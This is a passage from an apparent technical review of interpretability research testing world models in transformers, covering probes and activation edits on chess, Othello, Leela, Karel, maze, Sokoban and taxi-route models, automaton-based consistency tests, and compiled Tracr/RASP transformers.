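Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran almost 500,000 edits of this kind on a 12-layer model trained on 94 million games. They added up the probability the model gave to all legal tokens instead of sampling moves. For the unedited model, this total averaged 0.997 on the original board and 0.41 on the board with the piece removed. The edit raised the second figure to 0.888, closing about 81% of the gap between the two. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the direction of the edit mattered and not just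 its size.

The total is less affected by chance than a sample of five moves. But like the error counts for Othello, it does not measure how the model divides its probability among the legal moves.

### Where the edits fail

How well an edit worked depended heavily on the layer. In Davis and colleagues' model, edits to the first layer had very little effect. Edits worked best in layers 3 to 7 and less well after that, although probes read the board most accurately in layers 7 and 8. Their explanation, much like Brodjian and colleagues' for Othello, is that an edit can come too early or too late. Karvonen found a similar peak when he edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model, with success rates of 7.7% at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last. The first-layer result was much worse than with no edit, so a strong edit there must damage the model's play.

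Some pieces were also harder to remove than others, with the worst results for black queens on White's home row, especially on a1. A black pawn that reaches this row has to become another piece, usually a queen. The token for such a promotion occurs only about once in a thousand tokens, and most of the unedited model's illegal moves came right after a promotion. Davis and colleagues therefore suspect that the model had too few examples to learn these positions well. If they are right, the probe's direction may not be at fault. Scoring the unedited model on the same positions would help separate the two explanations.

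Two other kinds of edit did badly. Edits built from sparse autoencoder features were barely better than no edit. Edits that used activations from six tokens later in the same game gave a legal total of only 0.62 on the later board and 0.55 on the original one. Davis and colleagues call this second method patching, but they added the later activations at half strength instead of replacing the original ones. This mixed two positions, usually with different players to move, since six tokens normally make three turns. The low totals are therefore weak evidence against ordinary patching.

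A model can be edited successfully and still break the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and had each one play against an opponent that chose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made some illegal moves. One was trained on the same 16 million Lichess games as Karvonen's models. Against this opponent, it made an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

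Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board found by their probes has little influence on the predicted moves. In one test, the opponent tried to mislead the probe instead of the model. When the Lichess model then made an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 19% of cases, so a misread board could not explain most of the errors. But their probes read the final layer, where edits to the board work poorly in other chess models. The model could still use the board in its middle layers, and they did not make the edits that would test this.

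### Making the player stronger

Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating the players' skill could also help Karvonen's models predict the next move. A linear probe on the 16-layer model classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

To make the edit, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Karvonen then added this difference to the activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model played. The opponent was the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Each figure below is the win rate over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

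| Model and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding skill helped only a little from the standard position, and part of that gain may come from picking the best of several settings. The gain after random moves was much too large to explain that way. Karvonen suggests that the model treats a strange opening as a sign of weak players and so predicts weak moves, which the edit corrects. His probe classified 99.4% of the random openings as low-skill games. This fits his explanation, but the probe had only two classes to choose from and had not been trained on such positions.

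After Karvonen removes a pawn, the rules of chess determine whether each later move is legal, but not which move a player rated 2050 would choose or whether an edited model should win 43% or 60% of its games. Any edit that reduced blunders would raise the win rate, even if it did not make the model play more like a strong human. Steering a language model towards politeness is similar, because the average reply may become more polite but no single reply is the correct one.

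In some chess models skill is an input, so researchers do not have to find it in the activations. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which imitates human players at a chosen rating k. It represents the rating as

e(k) = (1 − k/5000) e_weak + (k/5000) e_strong,

where e_weak and e_strong are learned vectors. Raising the rating by 500 points thus adds a tenth of e_strong − e_weak. This is steering with a strength that has a known meaning, because the model learned it from games by players with those ratings. Real games at each rating could also serve as a statistical target, though only for positions that occur often enough.

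Litman switched off the attention heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a given move changed. For moves that attack the king and queen together, raising the skill setting from a rating of 700 to 2500 increased the average depth of the important heads by 0.52 to 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. The best layer for an edit may therefore depend on the skill setting.

Setting the model to a lower rating does not seem to erase its information about the board. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which an earlier model, Maia-2, blunders at low ratings and chooses the best move at high ones. They trained linear probes for 172 features of the position, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a given feature typically varied by 0.57 percentage points across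 the ratings. Yet at the lowest ratings the model chose the best move 14.4% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues raised this to 82.8% by retraining only the output layer, and to 42.7% by steering, compared with 16.3% for steering in random directions. The activations at low ratings evidently contain most of what is needed to find the better move. But retraining is much more flexible than adding a vector, because the output layer can learn a new way to use the activations. As Jiao and colleagues point out, the success of retraining does not show where the original model goes wrong.

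### Future moves in the Leela network

Strong players also think about positions that are not yet on the board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest engine built on a neural network. The full engine searches through many possible continuations, but the researchers used only the network that scores possible moves from the current board in one pass. This network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares, so they could change the activations at a single square.

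Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with one winning move and a best line worked out by a chess engine. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network has to choose only the first move. If it finds that move by looking ahead, information about the third move should matter, and they guessed that the network would store it at h4.

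For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra piece. They selected changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's, to avoid measuring simple rules of thumb. Then they ran Leela on the original board and patched in the activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's target and the squares that differed between the boards, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would leave 37%. A single attention head in layer 12 seemed to carry much of the information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting one number in that head to zero lowered the log odds by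 more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

The three results are good evidence that future moves affect Leela's choice. But the engine supplies only the best line, not the search, if any, that the network carries out. The network might follow the knight, pawn and rook moves in order, or it might recognise a familiar mating pattern that involves h4. In either case, it could respond to a patch on that square. There is also no correct size for the effect, because a network with one square's activations replaced at layer 10 no longer represents any actual board.

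The results also apply to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, about 22,500 of 900,000. In 83% of these, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the patching to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect when the opponent had just captured the piece from the third move, but little effect when the fifth move was a capture on the square the opponent had just moved to. Probes recovered some information about the seventh move, but not accurately. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the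 other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. He concludes that his experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A network may find the right line but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move from each of Leela's layers by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. Late layers tended to favour safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

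They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. This is plausible, but the same steering also led the model to solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before in a general collection, where there was no solution to override. The steering may partly work by favouring aggressive moves of any kind, which would help because 87.3% of the 8,648 puzzles involve a sacrifice.

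Sandmann and colleagues also had a more detailed reference than a list of legal moves. Leela's network is trained to match how often the full engine's search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the 8,648 puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the network's answers were errors by the standard of its own training. Researchers could run the same search on an edited board to get a target probability for every move. Unlike the rules of chess, however, this target would not be independent of the model, because the search uses a Leela network to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

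## Robot programs, mazes and street maps

Robots, mazes and street networks are simpler than chess in that they have no opponent. A short program can calculate the result of every step and often the single best route. Researchers have used such worlds to check probes and edits, and to test a model's outputs without looking at its activations.

### Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on programs for Karel, a robot that moves around an 8×8 grid of obstacles and markers. The programs use five instructions (move, turnLeft, turnRight, putMarker and pickMarker) and have no loops or conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state. Each training example gives five starting grids and the five grids the program turns them into, followed by the program.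 The states in between never appear in the text. After training on 500,000 random programs, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard executed each program as the model wrote it and trained probes to read the robot's state from the activations. The state consisted of the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. Average accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the largest of three probes.

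These results have two possible explanations. The activations may contain the robot's state, or they may contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. In the second case, the probe could learn to execute the list by itself, because its training labels are the correct states. Random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control, would not settle the matter, since no probe could obtain them by executing instructions. Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the instructions mean:

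1. Keep the model, its programs and its activations exactly as they were.
2. Give the instructions new meanings. In the "flip" version, turnLeft and turnRight swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, move means "turn left", turnRight means "move", turnLeft and pickMarker mean "turn right", and putMarker means "turn left".
3. Execute the same programs from the same starting grids with the new meanings, and record the new states.
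4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the original activations.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of the original probe.

Suppose the robot faces east and the program is move, turnRight, move. With the original meanings, the robot ends one square east and one square south of its start, facing south. In the flip version it ends one square east and one square north, facing north. In the adversarial version it turns north, moves one square and turns west.

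If the activations contain only the list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones. If they contain the robot's real state, the new probe should be less accurate, because it has to compute a different state from the real one, while the original probe only has to read the real one.

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
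| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the probes cannot have learned all of the semantics themselves. This is reasonable, but neither version is a perfect control. Without obstacles, the flipped path is a mirror image of the real one, so a probe can easily convert one into the other and the gap stays small. In the adversarial version, four of the five instructions turn the robot, compared with two originally, so the list may simply be harder to execute. The change in the gap during training also supports their conclusion. For the linear probe, the difference between the original and flip versions grew in the second half of training and closely tracked the proportion of correct programs (R² = 0.87).

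This control changes the labels but not the activations, so it cannot show whether the model uses the robot's state to choose the next instruction. Researchers could test that by editing the robot's direction in the activations and using a simulator to check whether the rest of the program still leads to the required grids.

### Opening a passage in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the activations of transformers trained to solve mazes. They described each maze as a list of connections between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each connection, followed by the start, the target and the path. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one correct path. Two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of test mazes. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in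 the text, while Terry encodes positions by rotating vectors inside the attention blocks.

Spies and colleagues used two methods to find where the models represent a maze's connections. First, they found attention heads in the first layer that gather the two cells of a connection at the semicolon after it. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, as do all four of Terry's. Second, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the first layer, and used decision trees to find the features that best predicted whether a given connection was present. Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan had two, one specific to the connection and one common to all connections. The two methods agreed, because replacing a head's output with its average over mazes without the connection changed the corresponding features.

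They then tested each connection's feature on 200 examples. To add a connection, they set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed in a small sample, and to remove it they set the feature to zero. The model then wrote a path, which they compared with the correct path in the altered maze. When an added connection created a shortcut, for example, the edit succeeded if the model took it. They counted only examples that the model had solved before the edit.

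Adding a connection worked more often than removing one. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs of a connection than on the absence of such signs. Part of the difference may also arise because setting the feature to zero removes the connection only at the semicolons. The two cells still appear side by side in the input text, where later layers could detect them.

Stan failed every removal test for a simpler reason. The tests started from mazes with one extra connection, which made the text longer than any in training, and Stan cannot solve such mazes even without an edit. Adding a connection through the features left the text at its usual length, and this worked in 35% of cases. So Stan could sometimes solve a maze when the extra connection was added in its activations, although it failed when the same connection was in the text. If the researchers had used Stan's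 output on the longer text as the reference response, they would have counted these successes as errors. The correct path avoids this problem because it depends only on the maze.

### Editing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited an agent's plan, whereas the edits to Othello boards and mazes changed a description of the world. They studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network trained by trial and error, not a language model. It updates its activations three times before every move, and each of its three layers has a separate vector for every square.

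Bush and colleagues defined two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes predicted both variables far better from the agent's activations than from the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved, which suggests that the agent was still refining its plan.

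For the edits, they built levels with a short and a long route to a solution, of which the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to redirect the agent and 200 to redirect a box. Edits in the last layer redirected the agent in 98.8% of cases and the box in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar length. The random vectors' success rate for redirecting the agent varied greatly from one set to another, so some sets must have worked quite often.

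Bush and colleagues knew in advance the layout of the level, the effect of every move and that the long route leads to a solution, but they did not know the agent's plan. They could label the squares only after watching the whole episode, so the labels come from the agent's behaviour. The rules of Sokoban also do not determine how an agent should respond to a worse plan. A good planner might reject it and return to the short route, which would count as a failed edit. The high success rates are strong evidence that the agent acts on these variables, but low rates would have been hard to interpret.

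### Testing a model against an automaton

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test models using only their outputs. They assume the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and rules for which tokens are allowed in each state and which state follows each token. They check whether the model's outputs are consistent with this automaton.

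Checking only the next token can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is already full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but on a board with 1,000 rows it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

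Suppose that column 1 has room for three more discs on board A and for two on board B, and that the other columns are the same and have plenty of space. Every sequence of one or two moves is then legal on both boards or on neither. The shortest continuation that tells them apart is to play column 1 three times, which is legal only on A. Vafa and colleagues call the set of continuations that are legal from one state and first become illegal from the other at their last token the Myhill–Nerode boundary. (The underlying theorem groups histories by which continuations they allow, much as causal states group them by the probabilities of those continuations.)

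A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. Vafa and colleagues use this to define two tests on a pair of sequences, s₁ and s₂:

- Compression uses sequences that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after s₁, and the pair fails if the model rejects any of them after s₂.
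- Distinction uses sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the proportion of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Precision starts from the model's own boundary, and is the proportion of it that the rules really do allow after s₁ but not after s₂.

Both tests are necessary. The model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 passes every compression test, because it treats all sequences alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

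### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route has a start, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end token. They trained one model on shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another on shortest paths after randomly changing the length of each street, and a third on random walks.

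| Training routes | Legal next turn | Current intersection (probe) | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it accepted the same continuations only about 10% of the time. A model can therefore predict the next turn almost perfectly and still be inconsistent about where the taxi can go.

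The inconsistency mattered when the taxi had to leave its route. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's turns with its lowest-ranked legal turn. For the shortest-path model, replacing 1% of turns reduced the proportion of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns. It was larger than the shortest-path model and had much more training data, but the kind of route in the training data probably matters more than model size. The model trained on noisy shortest paths did no better than the shortest-path model, although it was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many training routes as the shortest-path model.

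Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from each model, adding a new street whenever a model made an impossible turn. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone does not explain the strange streets.

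The scores depend on the threshold, ε. For the random-walk model, lowering ε from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ raised compression from 0.16 to 0.99 but reduced distinction recall to 0.11. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the model scored fairly high on both tests, with 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for distinction recall. The other two models scored below 0.5 on distinction precision and recall at every threshold.

### Random and championship Othello

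Li and colleagues trained one Othello model on random games and another on championship games. Both models nearly always predict legal moves on games like those they were trained on, but they got very different results on the automaton tests.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
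| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The detours replaced the model's move with a random legal one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the first model, but not the second, recovers the structure of the game.

The championship model's low scores are hard to interpret because, as with human chess, a perfect predictor of expert play would give many legal moves a probability below 1% and so reject continuations that the rules allow. It might also make different predictions after two move orders that lead to the same board, if different kinds of players prefer them. Shortest paths raise a similar problem, because they contain no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. The detour results are clearer evidence of a weakness, since the model only had to continue with legal moves. But they don't show whether it failed to track the board or tracked it but failed to use that information in unfamiliar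 positions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in general-purpose language models. They used puzzles about the seating order of three people, in which the state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements determined the full order, but it scored only 0.21 on compression.

### A good map inside a model with a bad one

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and found a much better map than its outputs had suggested. They computed a vector u for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18 of 48, they identified the taxi's position with 99.7% accuracy by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations.

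They then tested the vectors with an edit that "teleports" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are both one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the activations at layer 11 to

h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

The street map determines the correct move from T. The edited model ranked this move highest in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with vectors for random intersections. Directions from linear probes reached at most 59%. Beckmann and colleagues had chosen the strength of the edit on the same 200 cases, but the edit also worked on a larger set of 24,877, where it raised the average probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%. Even a perfect edit would not raise that probability to 100%, because the model learned from random walks, which often pass their destination and return later.

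They tested the streets in a similar way. They added the vector for one intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's vector became more active. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 intersections for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

The model's main problem seems to be keeping track of its position on this map. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap, because 244 dimensions contain 90% of their variation. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it and lead to an illegal turn. This happens most often late in a ride when the taxi is still far from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the states in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the map test, but they accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn.

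This also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test because of errors later, during the sampled continuations. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the original compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That closes only about a third of the gap to a perfect score, so either the edit was imperfect or something else also lowers the score.

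Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify (at least 90% of the time) 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model, but only 12.7% in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Their results correct Vafa and colleagues' conclusion for the random-walk model but support it for the other two, which do seem to lack a good map.

Other researchers now use the taxi tests to compare training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a transformer that also learns to predict its own next activations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that predicting several tokens at once improves compression but slightly reduces distinction precision, and proposes an extra training step that avoids this reduction. The compression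 score alone does not show whether such gains come from a better map or from more reliable tracking of the taxi's position.

### Learning a new task from a known law

A model may use its map or board for the task it learned but not for a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues test for this by training the model further on small, artificial tasks. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that good results on problems with a known world model would justify more confidence in cases where the truth is unknown.

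For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, shared by all move lists leading to that board. They trained the model on 100 labelled examples and had it predict the labels of other move lists, then repeated this with 100 sets of labels. An unseen board has no correct label, so they checked whether the predictions were consistent. Two lists that lead to the same board should always receive the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often receive different ones. On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than that of an uninformative model.

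The transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. The same network without earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore made the transformer worse at separating boards, even though 99.9% of its top predictions were legal. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same moves, scoring 0.46 for separating those and 0.63 for separating boards that allow different moves.

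This does not mean that the network had lost the information. In a separate experiment with more data, Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict whether there were more black or white discs. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the network without earlier training. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also gives similar vectors to intersections with the same legal turns, but they could still tell the intersections apart. The test measures how a network generalises from a few examples, so a network can score low even when edits to the board succeed.

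The best-known experiment concerns gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Finally, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

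One objection is that the orbit of a light planet reveals almost nothing about its mass, so the model could not have learned the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by adding two known forces from every test orbit to the training data, leaving distance as the only factor that varied within an orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed too. In a smaller test, three leading language models in mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly predicted the forces poorly from ten known values per orbit. The prompt did not identify the values as forces.

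In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to choices in the original design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Even after training, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from the token vectors had an R² of only about 0.86, too inaccurate for calculating distances well.

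Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. Given a long history of positions, their transformer learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, its activations represented the gravitational force. A network can predict the orbit accurately with either method, so its accuracy does not show which one it has learned. Brodjian and colleagues' experiments with Rayworld also suggest that limiting a network's access to the history can change what it represents.

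## Transformers built or trained to contain a known circuit

For small tasks, researchers can choose a network's method in advance instead of inferring it from behaviour. They write the method as a program, then either compile it into weights or train a network to follow it. They then know the network's circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry out the program, and can use it to check edits and test methods that search for circuits.

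### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. Two sequences come built in. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A program combines such sequences with three main kinds of operation:

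- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a feedforward block does. For "hello", `3 * indices` is 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.
- `select` compares two sequences and records which positions each position should read. The result is a table of ones and zeros, much like an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does. A position that selects the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30 receives 15.

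Most work on RASP lets a position read later positions, which a next-token prediction model cannot do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) therefore defines RASP-L, a restricted version for such models.

A transformer trained on a task may not learn the obvious RASP program for it. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their RASP programs with those of trained transformers and found that agreement varied, with only a partial match for reversing a string.

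### From code to attention to output

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks at the selected positions, which gives the fraction of them that are x's.

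Tracr first computes which values each variable can take. It then converts each elementwise operation into a feedforward block and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It arranges these parts in layers so that every step comes after the steps it depends on, and it assigns each variable its own directions in the residual stream.

The attention head has to reproduce the table of ones and zeros using softmax. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and the others a score of 0. A special token at the start of every input gets a score of 50, so a position attends to it only if it has selected nothing else. At the third position, three tokens have a score of 100, and softmax gives each of them a weight of almost exactly 1/3. For the input "x a c x", the compiled model computes the following:

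| Token | is_x | Attention to the four tokens | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

The model has two attention blocks, each followed by a feedforward block. The first feedforward block computes `is_x`, the second attention block computes `frac_prevs`, and the other two blocks do nothing. Of the 14 numbers in the residual stream, 12 represent the input and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

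Languages other than RASP can also be compiled into transformers. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compile PSL, a language that can express any computation, into a modified transformer that uses only discrete attention.

### Marking a patch right or wrong

Unlike with an Othello model, researchers know the algorithm a compiled transformer runs and the component that carries out each step. They can therefore calculate the correct result of patching each component.

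Suppose we run the model on "x a c x" and patch in activations from a run on "a x x c", at the third position only. The program gives these correct outputs:

| Component patched | Correct output |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| First attention block | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| First feedforward block | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 |
| Second attention block | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Second feedforward block | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

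Patching the first feedforward block changes the marks from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 1, 1. The fourth position also reads the third mark, so its output changes too. Patching the second attention block replaces a final output that no other position reads, so the fourth output stays the same. This rules out the claim that the second attention block detects x's, because the patch would then have raised the fourth output to 3/4.

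The correct outputs are exact numbers, so researchers can measure the size of an error. When an experiment fails, they can inspect every step to find out why.

### Why compiled weights make an easy test

A method that works on such a network may still fail on a trained one. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that no features share directions. Trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions, called superposition. Tracr also wastes space. In the example, half of the blocks do nothing, and Tracr reserves a direction in the residual stream for `frac_prevs` from the start, although only the third block writes to it.

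Each variable also lies along its own axis, so a researcher can read it from a single number, and a method could score well by exploiting this. RASP excludes much of what language models do, because its attention patterns are all-or-nothing and it cannot express a component that makes some next tokens slightly more likely. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

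They tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained one matrix that maps its D numbers to a smaller number d wherever a block writes to it, and used the transpose wherever a block reads from it. All other weights stayed fixed. If hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ the corresponding output in the compressed one, they minimised

(error in the final output) + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖².

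The `frac_prevs` model worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. When it was compressed to 8, the compression matrix gave mostly separate directions to `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input feature for x, made the position features overlap, and discarded the input features for a, b and c. The result looks more like a trained network than the uncompressed model does.

For a program that sorts numbers, however, compression changed how the model works. The program finds each number's new position by counting the smaller numbers, and a second attention block then moves the number there. The compiled model stores the position as a category, with a separate direction for each possible position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model was about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to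 how the position was stored, which in the compressed model seemed to be as a single number. The program no longer described the network exactly, even though the training had penalised differences from the compiled model at every layer.

Compression also leaves the structure of the network unchanged. As Gupta and colleagues note, components that were entirely zero stay in the model.

### Training a network to follow a program

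One alternative is to train an ordinary transformer to respond to patches as the program does. Geiger and colleagues introduced this method, interchange intervention training (IIT), in 2022, before they developed DAS.

Each program variable V is paired in advance with some components of the network, Π(V). Let P(b; V ← s) be the program's output on input b when V takes the value it would have on input s, and N(b; Π(V) ← s) the network's output after the matching patch. The IIT loss adds up

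loss[ P(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) ]

over pairs of inputs, b and s. A second term compares the network's ordinary output with the correct answer.

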